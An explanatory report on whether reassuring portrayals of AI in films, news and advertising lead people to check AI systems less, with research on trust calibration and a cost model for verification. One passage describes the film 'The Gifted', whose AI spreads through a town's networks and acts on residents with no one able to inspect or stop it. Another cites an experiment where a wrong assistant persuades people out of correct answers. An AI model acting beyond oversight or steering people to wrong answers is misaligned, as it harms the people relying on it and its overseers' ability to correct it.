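# Reassuring depictions of AI and how closely people watch it

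## What are reassuring depictions, and what is calibrated oversight?

A reassuring depiction of artificial intelligence (AI) is any public portrayal of an AI system as safe, kind or dependable. It may be a film, an advertisement, a product name, a news item or a government statement. AI systems make mistakes, and people catch some of them by checking. Reassuring depictions are a concern because a person who has heard mostly good things about a system may check it less often than its record warrants. Oversight is everything people do to notice and correct an AI system's failures, from reading one output to inspecting a whole company.

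Depictions differ in what they claim and who is responsible for them. Fiction makes no claim about any product. At most, a loyal robot in a children's film leaves an impression of what such machines are like. Marketing comes from the seller and describes a particular product, sometimes mostly through its name, as when a carmaker calls a driver-assistance feature "autopilot". News coverage is supposed to be accurate, but a reporter who covers the record score and leaves out the failed trial can give an overly favorable impression without writing a false sentence. Official language, such as a certificate or a minister's speech about trustworthy AI, is unusual because it gives everyone else a good reason to check less if officials really did inspect the system.

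Users, operators and regulators all check AI systems. Users read a chatbot's answer or follow a route on a phone. Operators supervise a system as part of their job, like a pilot with the autopilot engaged. Regulators inspect products and firms on behalf of people who never see inside them. A user discovers a wrong recipe the same day but may discover a wrong legal citation only in court, and a regulator who skips an inspection may never learn what it would have found. For all three groups, vigilance means the attention and checking a person actually gives a system. Evidence of vigilance has to come from behaviour, such as seconds of gaze, sources opened or inspections made, because people's opinions about AI are a poor guide to how closely they check it.

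### Liking, trusting and checking

Liking a system means finding it pleasant, while trusting it means expecting it to do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review AI researchers still cite for its definitions, add that the person must have something to lose, and they class trust as an attitude. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or leaving it in charge, without checking. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, as when an operator fully trusts a controller but lacks the time to switch it on.

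*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot's friendliness had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. In the experiment, 407 people in the United Kingdom decided whether a fictional city should approve a flood-risk budget that experts recommended. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using a neutral tone with some participants and greetings, praise and emojis with others. Participants noticed the warmth, but in every version 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it. People who rated the chatbot as more competent followed it more, but that correlation does not show that making a chatbot friendlier would win it more followers. The scenario had no right answer and nothing at stake, and participants already found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, so a starker contrast in tone might have had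 a larger effect.

People can rely more on a source they trust less. Students in the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human teaching staff more reliable than AI but turned to AI more, partly because it was available at two in the morning. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the experiments on automation and found that the average correlation between people's trust and their dependence was quite low. When a system was made more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Questionnaires about complacency have predicted behavior even less well. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as complacent about automation caught 53.4% of its failures and those who scored as wary caught 18.7%.

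Lee and See distinguish trust in a system's performance (how well it does its job), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it, and so whether it is meant to help the user). *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that operators with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. Trust in process or purpose showed no such relationship. Three correlational experiments are limited evidence, but they suggest that portraying AI as competent may reduce checking more than portraying it as kind.

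Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured opinions and reliance in the same people. In one experiment, participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had right and felt sure of. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right talked 67% out of their right answer, and the one that had been wrong talked 21% out of theirs. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants without feedback still rated the two assistants differently for deceptiveness, even though their reliance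 on the two did not clearly differ.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They add resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability; a person with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole.

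Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out a stricter requirement from the automation literature, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Someone who trusts an excellent tool only because of an advertisement has the right amount of trust for a bad reason, and may well trust the next version just as much even if it is worse.

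Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for the behaviour that follows from poor calibration. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will perform the work that remains. A clerk with far too many automated decisions to sign off may miss errors even if they have never seen a reassuring advertisement.

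Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Framework of Automation Use* that whether reliance counts as misuse depends on what a rational decision maker would have done. Their volunteers looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second, with a computer's verdict to help. The probability of a mistake was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so people erred more by following it than by ignoring it. In related experiments, people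 saw the verdict only after committing to their own answer, and they erred more by ignoring it than by following it. Even among participants who knew the computer was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose to base their reward on their own answers.

AI researchers now more often write about over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, measures appropriate reliance with two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines a user who accepts everything from an accurate system as merely complying, however good the results. That definition leaves out the effort of telling good output from bad, which sometimes makes accepting everything sensible.

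### When checking pays

Suppose that checking one output takes 2 minutes, that an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, and that a check catches every error. If *p* is the share of outputs that contain an error, skipping the check wastes an average of 60*p* minutes per output. Checking therefore saves time on average when *p* exceeds 2/60, or about 3.3%.

Now let people be wrong about *p*.

| True error rate | Believed error rate | What the person does | Average cost per output | Lowest possible cost | Loss from the wrong belief |
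|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Skips the check | 3 min | 2 min | 1 min |
| 1% | 20% | Checks | 2 min | 0.6 min | 1.4 min |
| 20% | 5% | Checks | 2 min | 2 min | None |
| 3% | 1% | Skips the check | 1.8 min | 1.8 min | None |

Someone who believes the rate is 1% when it is 5% stops checking and loses a minute per output. Someone persuaded by frightening stories that the rate is 20% when it is 1% keeps checking and wastes 1.4 minutes per output. In the bottom two rows, people misjudge the rate by a factor of three or four but lose nothing by it, because the true and believed rates fall on the same side of 3.3%.

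With these numbers, being too alarmed wastes more time than being too reassured, but the reverse is true when the stakes are higher. If an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes, the threshold for checking drops to about 0.33%, the reassured person loses 28 minutes per output by not checking, and the frightened person is right to check.

Real checks miss things. Let *d* be the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of checking. Skipping costs *pL* on average. Checking costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for the errors that slip through anyway. So checking pays when

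*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If a reader catches only half the errors, the threshold in the two-minute example doubles to 6.7%, and a 5% error rate no longer justifies the effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that *d* also changes with accuracy, because a more accurate system makes rarer errors and human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. For a very accurate system with very high stakes, a different kind of check may be better than more reading.

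Checking is also a matter of degree. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the share of errors caught as 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where *s* is the effort spent and α is how effective that effort is. Each extra unit of effort catches fewer additional errors. When α is 1, one unit catches two thirds of errors, two units catch four fifths, and three catch six sevenths. If a unit is one minute and an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, the expected time lost to checking and errors is lowest with about 43 seconds of checking per output when the error rate is 5%, and about 3 seconds when it is 1%. Someone who believes the rate is 1% when it is really 5% would therefore still check, but only briefly. In the model's illustrative case, the institution also has more at stake than the worker who verifies the output. A worker who spends the effort while someone else bears the loss from errors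 will tend to check too little, even with accurate beliefs.

The relevant *p* is the one for the task at hand. A system might err on 1% of outputs overall, but on 0.5% of the routine nine tenths of its work and 5.5% of the difficult tenth. A user in the two-minute example who relied on a truthful advertisement of 99% accuracy would skip every check, including those on the difficult tenth, where checking is worthwhile. For much the same reason, *From Process to Evidence* connects lawyers' duty to verify in proportion to the task and tool with Lee and See's idea of specificity.

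Reassurance is therefore harmful only when it makes people trust a system more than its reliability justifies. If an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 5% to 1%, people who hear of it and stop checking save 1.4 minutes per output, and they are right to stop, even though some errors now get past them. So a count of missed failures cannot show by itself that people watch too little. Lee and See allow for this among operators, citing the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that imperfect monitoring may best balance the effort of looking against the chance of a fault. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* computes the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation and finds that it was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This suggests that greater reliability does not always justify less checking.

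Regulators also have to consider totals. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half. An official could truthfully say that reviews were more accurate than ever, even though more harmful applications were approved that year.

### From depiction to missed failure

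According to the hypothesis that reassuring depictions weaken oversight, people see a depiction, it changes what they believe about a system, they check the system less as a result, and they miss failures that the right amount of checking would have caught.

Each link needs its own evidence. For exposure, researchers have to establish what people see, which may differ from what studios and companies release. To show that exposure changes belief, they must assign portrayals at random or follow the same people over time, since people who already like AI may choose the friendlier films. Theories of media influence such as cultivation (slow shaping by recurring patterns) and framing (making some aspects stand out) concern this link. Here researchers should measure beliefs about reliability, such as how many answers in a hundred people expect to be wrong, rather than general feelings about AI.

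To show that people's beliefs about an AI system change how closely they check it, an experimenter has to change the beliefs, keep the system the same and record what people do. Records of real conversations are only partly useful for this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users say next but reveal little about private beliefs or later decisions. To judge whether the checking is calibrated, researchers must know where the failures are, usually because they planted them, and compare the harm from missed failures with the effort of checking more closely.

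An effect at one link of the chain does not guarantee an effect at the next. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the change in belief named in its title, but only "nuanced effects" on reliance. Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose exposure correlated with belief at 0.3, belief with checking at 0.3, and checking with missed failures at 0.3, which are all respectable correlations in social psychology. If the relationships were linear and nothing else connected exposure to missed failures, the two would correlate at 0.027, too little for most studies to detect. An average that small could still hide large effects on a few people. In the two-minute example, a film that moves someone's belief from 20% to 5% does not change whether they check, but one that moves it from 5% to 1% makes them stop checking.

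Hearsay can change people's behaviour. Lee and See cite Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) on warning signals: false alarms slow people's responses, and gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the slowing. This false reassurance made people quicker to heed the alarm, so the direction of the effect depends on what the system is for. A depiction can also affect oversight without changing the watcher's beliefs, for instance when a manager believes the brochure and cuts the staff who do the checking.

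How closely people monitor automation also affects how much they trust it. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A person who stops checking doesn't collect the evidence that would correct their belief. The participants whom Jones and colleagues left without feedback were in a similar position.

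## How reassuring are the depictions of AI that people now see?

People who worry about reassuring depictions of AI assume that the public sees a lot of them. Many people in the technology industry think instead that films have taught the public to fear AI, and since 2025 some of them have paid filmmakers for friendlier stories. Both sides can find evidence for their view, because fiction, news and advertising portray AI quite differently.

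### Friendly and menacing machines in fiction

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, in which manufactured workers rise up and kill nearly all of humanity. The best-known later examples include HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the killing machine in *The Terminator* (1984).

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of such plots, and in the 1940s he wrote about robots that had to obey three laws. A robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In many of the stories, these laws, which sound like a guarantee, have a consequence that the engineers did not foresee. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot sent to fetch selenium on Mercury ends up circling the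 selenium pool, because its unusually strong drive for self-preservation balances a casually worded order. One of the engineers breaks the loop by putting himself in danger, so that the first law overrides the others. Although Asimov's robots are friendly, the people in the stories still spend most of their time working out what has gone wrong with them.

Later friendly machines tend to need less supervision. Astro Boy, created by the Japanese artist Osamu Tezuka in the early 1950s, is a heroic robot child whom a scientist built to replace his dead son. Rosie, a robot maid, keeps house for the family in *The Jetsons* (1962). In *Star Wars* (1977), R2-D2 repairs spacecraft and breaks into computer systems, and hardly anyone checks his work. Baymax, the inflatable nurse of *Big Hero 6* (2014), becomes dangerous only when his young owner removes the chip that makes him a nurse.

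*WALL-E* (2008) has a lovable robot and a bad one, a spaceship's autopilot that follows an old secret order to keep the passengers from returning to Earth. The passengers have let machines do everything for generations, and the captain has to struggle to his feet to switch the autopilot off. A child who remembers only the lovable robot misses much of what the film shows about supervising machines.

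Friendly and menacing machines in films differ much more in their goals than in how well they work. The Terminator is frightening because it is capable. HAL is a partial exception, since the first sign of trouble is its wrong prediction that a part will fail, which the crew discover by removing and testing the part. But few famous film characters resemble a well-meaning chatbot that invents a legal citation. If trust in performance is the main thing that reduces checking, as Sato and colleagues' results suggest, even a frightening film might reassure people on the point that most affects checking, which is whether the machine gets its answers right.

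### What researchers have counted

*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
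| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against people |

Control connects the two columns, because a machine that does all the work is a blessing while people are in charge of it and a threat once they are not. This classification is useful for interpreting an individual film, but it doesn't count depictions, so it cannot show whether friendly machines outnumber hostile ones.

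Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues (2022) came closer to counting in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They worked with critics and writers to select 115 AI systems from science fiction, scored each on nine characteristics, and found four clusters: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. Because they chose the 115 partly for variety, the sample can show what kinds of AI writers have imagined, but it is weak evidence of which kinds an ordinary viewer sees.

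Researchers have done more counting in the news, where the older results lean towards reassurance. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid people to rate passages about AI from 30 years of the *New York Times*. Optimistic passages outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one, although worries about losing control of AI grew towards the end of the period. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that reporters mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically.

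In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) offer a likely reason for the favorable tone of the coverage. They read 760 articles that six British news outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. A journalist covering a product launch starts with the seller's description of the product, and may have no independent test to compare it with.

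Those three samples end before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the tone seems to have darkened since. Roe and Perkins (2023) found many warnings of danger in 671 British headlines from the first months of 2023. By autumn 2026 the CNN reporter Zoe Sottile wrote of ever more horrifying headlines about AI. That is one journalist's impression, not a count, but the old ratio of two or three to one may no longer hold.

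### Google's short films

Since April 2025, Google has been trying to change how fiction portrays AI through AI on Screen, a programme of short films it commissions with the talent manager and producer Range Media Partners. Google wrote in *A short film program to explore AI on screen* that films have shaped how people imagine AI, and that new ones could show "the ways we want to coexist with this technology". It planned to commission the shorts over 18 months and hoped to turn some into features.

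The first film, *Sweetwater*, stars its director Michael Keaton as a dead celebrity's son who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his mother. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* connects the plot to "generative ghosts", or digital versions of dead relatives. In the second, *Lucid*, a couple who find their lives suffocating risk everything on a device for sharing dreams. In Cave and Dihal's scheme, *Sweetwater* is about the hope for immortality and *Lucid* about the hope for gratification, and each plot also suggests the matching fear.

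Google also has commercial reasons to want a friendlier image for AI. The *Los Angeles Times*, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Tries Funding Short Films Showing 'Less Nightmarish' Visions of AI*, observed that the company has a lot at stake in persuading consumers that AI can be a force for good. It added that AI companies face lawsuits that may go before juries, so public distrust could hurt them in court. Mira Lane, Google's vice president for technology and society, told the newspaper that Google was not pushing its products in the films and that the filmmakers did not use AI to make them. Wong and Lee (2025), in *Google-Backed Film Presents a Softer AI*, confirm that no Google AI product appears in *Sweetwater*, but note that Google has its own holographic communication system.

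Critics were blunt about the programme. In *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*, Newcombe noted that Lane's LinkedIn profile described work on how to "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". She also reported that 100 Zeros, Google's film and television venture with Range, had quietly put marketing money into *Cuckoo*, an independent horror film. The critic William Schwartz, in *Google’s AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*, called *Sweetwater* "AI agitprop" and was pleased that Academy Award voters had passed it over.

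"Propaganda" fairly describes the motive that Newcombe documents, but it fits the plots less well. They involve a grieving man startled by a hologram of his mother and desperate people who gamble on a dream machine, and neither situation obviously promotes the technology. The films may soften the image of AI by making it intimate and sad instead of murderous, but they don't seem to contain any claim about how often AI is right.

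### The Future Vision XPRIZE and *The Gifted*

In March 2026, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs competitions for feats such as private spaceflight, announced a larger effort. *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* is a $3.5 million film contest backed by Google, Range and the software company Salesforce. XPRIZE asked entrants for a three-minute film or trailer and a written treatment of up to 12 pages, depicting a "hopeful vision of humanity's technology-enabled future".

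XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, is tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. If people see only bleak futures, Diamandis asked in an interview for *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), "why would you want to live there?" Diamandis's model is *Star Trek*, which Diamandis watched as a child and which inspired companies in health, space and education, according to Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative*. Moonshots, the events company behind the award ceremony, calls the usual depictions of ruined cities "a failure of imagination" and argues that people wrote about submarines and video calls decades before anyone built them. *beaming earth for what its worth*, from an entrant's newsletter, eleprocon, quotes Diamandis describing the film contest as "an intentional cultural intervention".

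These are arguments about morale and invention. A hopeful film might well inspire a future engineer, but it could also lead another viewer to overestimate the chatbot on their phone. The sponsors have not claimed that the films will help anyone judge how reliable AI is.

Diamandis also exaggerates the problem. In the interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, he challenged people to name one positive film about technology, and he told the Observer that all of Hollywood's films of the last couple of decades paint dystopian pictures. *WALL-E* and *Big Hero 6* both came out in that period and won the Academy Award for best animated feature.

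The organisers said they received more than 2,500 entries. In an update to its announcement, XPRIZE acknowledged concerns about the judging process and the content of some videos. It took those videos down, explained that a partner had been managing the reviews, and promised to play an active role in the final rounds.

In September 2026, the grand prize went to *The Gifted*, a trailer by an independent filmmaker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized. It follows an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his late mother from her texts, voice and diary (Mega, 2026, *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*). In Astro Boy's story, it was a father who replaced his son. Synthesized used AI to make the trailer, which the rules allowed, and the prize brings a $2.5 million investment in a feature film. The judges included Lane and an executive from Salesforce.

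Mega writes that the boy's AI starts to affect the world "in unexpected ways". *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's own announcement, reports that what emerges across the town's networks "quietly cares for his entire community". Together, the two accounts describe an AI system, built by a child, that has spread through a town's networks and begun to act on its residents in unexpected ways. Neither account mentions anyone who inspects the system or who could correct it or switch it off. A real network administrator who found such a system would treat it as a security incident, even if it seemed kind.

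The audience can be confident that the AI is kind because the film shows them the results. The townspeople are in a much worse position to judge, because if the AI works quietly, they may not know there is anything to check, and if it misjudged who needed help, they might never trace the harm back to it. Unlike the people who look after real networks, a screenwriter can decide that the AI never makes mistakes, so that no harm comes from failing to check it.

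A three-minute trailer has little room to show audits, and the feature may still give an adult the job of finding out what is going on. According to Internshala's listing, *Sci-Fi film competition*, the rules let characters face intense danger as long as humanity works things out in the end through struggle, courage and technology, so a thriller about engineers who catch and repair a dangerous fault in an AI system would have been eligible.

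An earlier contest also asked for hopeful depictions of AI, but its format left more room to describe oversight. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, ran a *Worldbuilding Competition* that asked entrants to describe a good world in 2045. In that world, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, had to have existed for at least five years. Entrants also had to write a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045. It is hard to fill in 24 years of history without addressing how people kept AI under control.

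The sponsored films have so far added little to what the public sees. AI on Screen's shorts run 15 to 20 minutes and Google aimed them at festivals, while *The Gifted* has yet to be made into a feature. A single successful animated film from a major studio reaches far more people than all of them combined.

### Hostile films about technology companies

Audiences in autumn 2026 were more likely to hear about films that portray technology founders in an unflattering light. Sottile (2026) lists several in *Hollywood turns on big tech*. *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, opens at Christmas. Altman told an interviewer that the trailer "looks like an awful movie". *The Social Reckoning* stars Jeremy Strong as a domineering Mark Zuckerberg, and Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk* runs for four hours. The list also includes a series about Sam Bankman-Fried,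 the jailed founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, and a documentary about Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed in scandal.

Katie Drummond, the editor-in-chief of *WIRED*, told Sottile that the trend reflects "well-founded resentment" of wealthy people who push technology on everyone else. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, suggests that such films could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Documentary makers have criticized the technology more directly. In *Ghost in the Machine*, more than 30 experts trace the history of today's AI models. The Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* recommends the film to people who are tired of being told to look things up on ChatGPT.

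These films make it hard to claim that people see only friendly portrayals of AI. But most are about a founder's character, and some of the founders have nothing to do with AI. A viewer could leave *Artificial* convinced that Altman is untrustworthy and still paste an answer from ChatGPT into a report without reading it. In Lee and See's terms, the film would have lowered the viewer's trust in the system's purpose but not in its performance. Finding out whether audiences respond this way would take experiments.

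### Advertisements and product announcements

Advertisements mostly reassure viewers that a product works. Sellers choose the examples, so viewers usually don't see the failures. One exception was an advertisement Google made for the 2025 Super Bowl, in which a Wisconsin cheese merchant used its Gemini model to write a product description. The text on screen put Gouda at 50% to 60% of the world's cheese consumption, which is far too high. The small print described the feature as a writing aid that was "not intended to be factual". The BBC reported that Google remade the advertisement after a blogger pointed out the mistake. A Google executive had first defended the figure by saying that several websites gave it and that users could always check the results.

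So the advertisement did advise viewers to be careful, but in letters that few of them would read. Its main images showed a busy person getting finished text from a machine. AI companies often present their products this way, with the abilities prominent and the warnings easy to miss. For example, OpenAI has long printed a reminder under ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes, while its launch presentations focus on how capable the new model is.

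Some sellers state an accuracy figure, which makes it possible to estimate how much time a buyer would lose by trusting it. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing put the accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, not much better than tossing a coin. A buyer who believed the advertisement would have expected an error rate of 2%, below the 3.3% at which checking started to save time in the earlier two-minute example. At the 47% error rate found in testing, skipping the two-minute check wastes an average of about 28 minutes per output.

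Even an accurate announcement can leave out how often a model errs, which people need to know to decide whether to check its answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that, with web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than the older GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o had erred in 20% of its answers, GPT-5 would err in 11%, and in the two-minute example every answer would still be worth checking. Developers publish detailed test results in the technical reports that accompany new models, but those reports are long, and presumably far fewer people read them than see the advertisements.

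Reassuring depictions of AI appear mostly in what sellers publish about their products and in news stories that take their facts from sellers. Fiction is mixed, and its friendliest machines are often in children's films and in worlds clearly unlike the present. This matters for oversight because viewers can use an advertised system the same evening, which usually isn't true of a system in a film.

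The evidence for this ranking is uneven. The studies of news counted articles and headlines without weighting them by readership, so a front-page story and a paragraph in the business section could count the same. Cave and Dihal likewise counted 300 works without weighting them by hours of viewing. No published study appears to put films, news and advertising on one scale and weight them by audience. Researchers also tend to record only whether a portrayal is positive or negative, which doesn't separate how kind the AI is from how competent it is. It would help to know what share of AI advertisements give any error rate for the task they show, which a few people could find out in a week from a sample.

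## Do stories about friendly machines change what people believe about AI?

Fiction and news seem to influence people's opinions of AI, but the measured effects are small. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about what people have watched and how they feel about AI or robots. In a few experiments, researchers randomly chose who saw a film or read a text. Nearly all of these researchers measured attitudes, such as support for AI research or willingness to use a robot, and did not ask how often people expect a machine to be wrong, which is the belief that matters most for whether people check its work.

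### Three routes from media to belief

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to recurring patterns in media gradually shapes people's beliefs about the world. The American researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s by asking questions for which the answer implied by television differed from official statistics, such as how likely a person is to encounter violence in a given week. People who watched a lot of television were more likely to give the television answer. For AI, that answer would presumably be that machines succeed at what they try to do, because film robots, whether kind or murderous, are usually competent.

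The correlations in this research are consistent but small. Across 406 samples since the 1970s, the average correlation between television viewing and the beliefs studied is 0.107. If people were divided at the midpoint into heavier and lighter viewers, a correlation of that size would put about 53% of the heavier viewers and 47% of the lighter ones in the half of the population that holds the belief more strongly. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) reports a similar average of 0.123 for social media, across 66 samples. These correlations don't show whether media changed people's beliefs or people chose media that suited the beliefs they already had.

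A story might also change someone's mind in an evening. Psychologists call the experience of being absorbed in a story "transportation". In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that absorbed readers argue with a story less, and so adopt beliefs that match it even when they know it is invented. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe experiments in which people answered questions about the real world with false facts from a story they had just read. People did this less when the setting was fantastical. A care robot in an ordinary kitchen may therefore influence viewers more than a robot on a distant planet.

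Framing means making some aspects of a subject stand out. A headline can do it, without years of viewing or absorption in a story. Two frames are common in news about new technology. The social progress frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve lives, while the Pandora's box frame presents it as a danger that may get out of control. Readers who already know both sides may still lean towards the one they have just read about.

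### Two experiments

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how framing and pictures affect support for AI in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could spell the end of humanity, some read both, and some read neither. They were separately randomly assigned to see no picture, pictures of Amazon's smart speaker and the Siri logo, pictures of two real personal robots, or pictures of the film villains Ultron and the Terminator. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a support score from 0 to 4.

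People who read the hopeful sentence had an average score of 2.59, compared with 2.41 for those who read the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time. Neither group differed clearly from the people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55.

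The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Average support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence to 2.70 among those who saw Amazon's speaker and Siri with the hopeful one. Some of that gap comes from comparing the extremes of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points. Still, picture and text matched in both the highest and lowest groups, as some earlier research on framing would suggest.

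These results came from a one-sentence headline, and people answered the questions immediately after reading it. The effect might be gone by the next morning, though years of similar headlines might have a larger one.

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, in which a service robot looks after an aging jewel thief with memory problems, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about a would-be time traveller, not robots. The students found the two films equally absorbing. Those who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what care robots could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But their willingness to use such a robot for themselves or their relatives was only 0.16 points higher just after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and either difference could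 easily be due to chance.

The researchers emphasize an indirect effect instead. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of care robots. Those with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their own principles better, and those who felt that way were more willing to use one. Together, these steps amount to a 0.30-point rise in willingness. If this indirect effect is genuine, something else about the film must have made students less willing, because the total rise was only 0.16. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off. Another possible reason is that the robot in the film helps its owner commit burglaries because the planning is good for his mind. However, only the choice of film was random, so some students may have said that robots fitted their principles because they already liked the idea of robots.

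The experiment was also very small. Appel and colleagues would have needed about 1,100 students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, like the one between the hopeful and frightening sentences. Their result is compatible with either no effect on willingness or quite a large one.

### News and science fiction over six months

Six months after the 2020 survey, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Because they knew each person's earlier opinion, they could examine whether media habits predicted a change in it.

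People who followed technology news nearly every day did become more supportive of AI than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the same scale from 0 to 4. That figure accounts for differences in education, politics, religion and several other characteristics. The direction matches the tone of the news at the time. Brewer and colleagues found the social progress frame in 55% of 114 stories from major US newspapers and television news programmes over those months, and the Pandora's box frame in 33%.

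By itself, watching science fiction predicted almost no change in support for AI. The estimated difference between daily viewers and people who rarely watched was 0.06 points, with a margin of error from about −0.12 to 0.24. This is better evidence against a large effect of fiction than a small experiment would be, but it can't separate friendly films from menacing ones, which might have opposite effects that cancel out.

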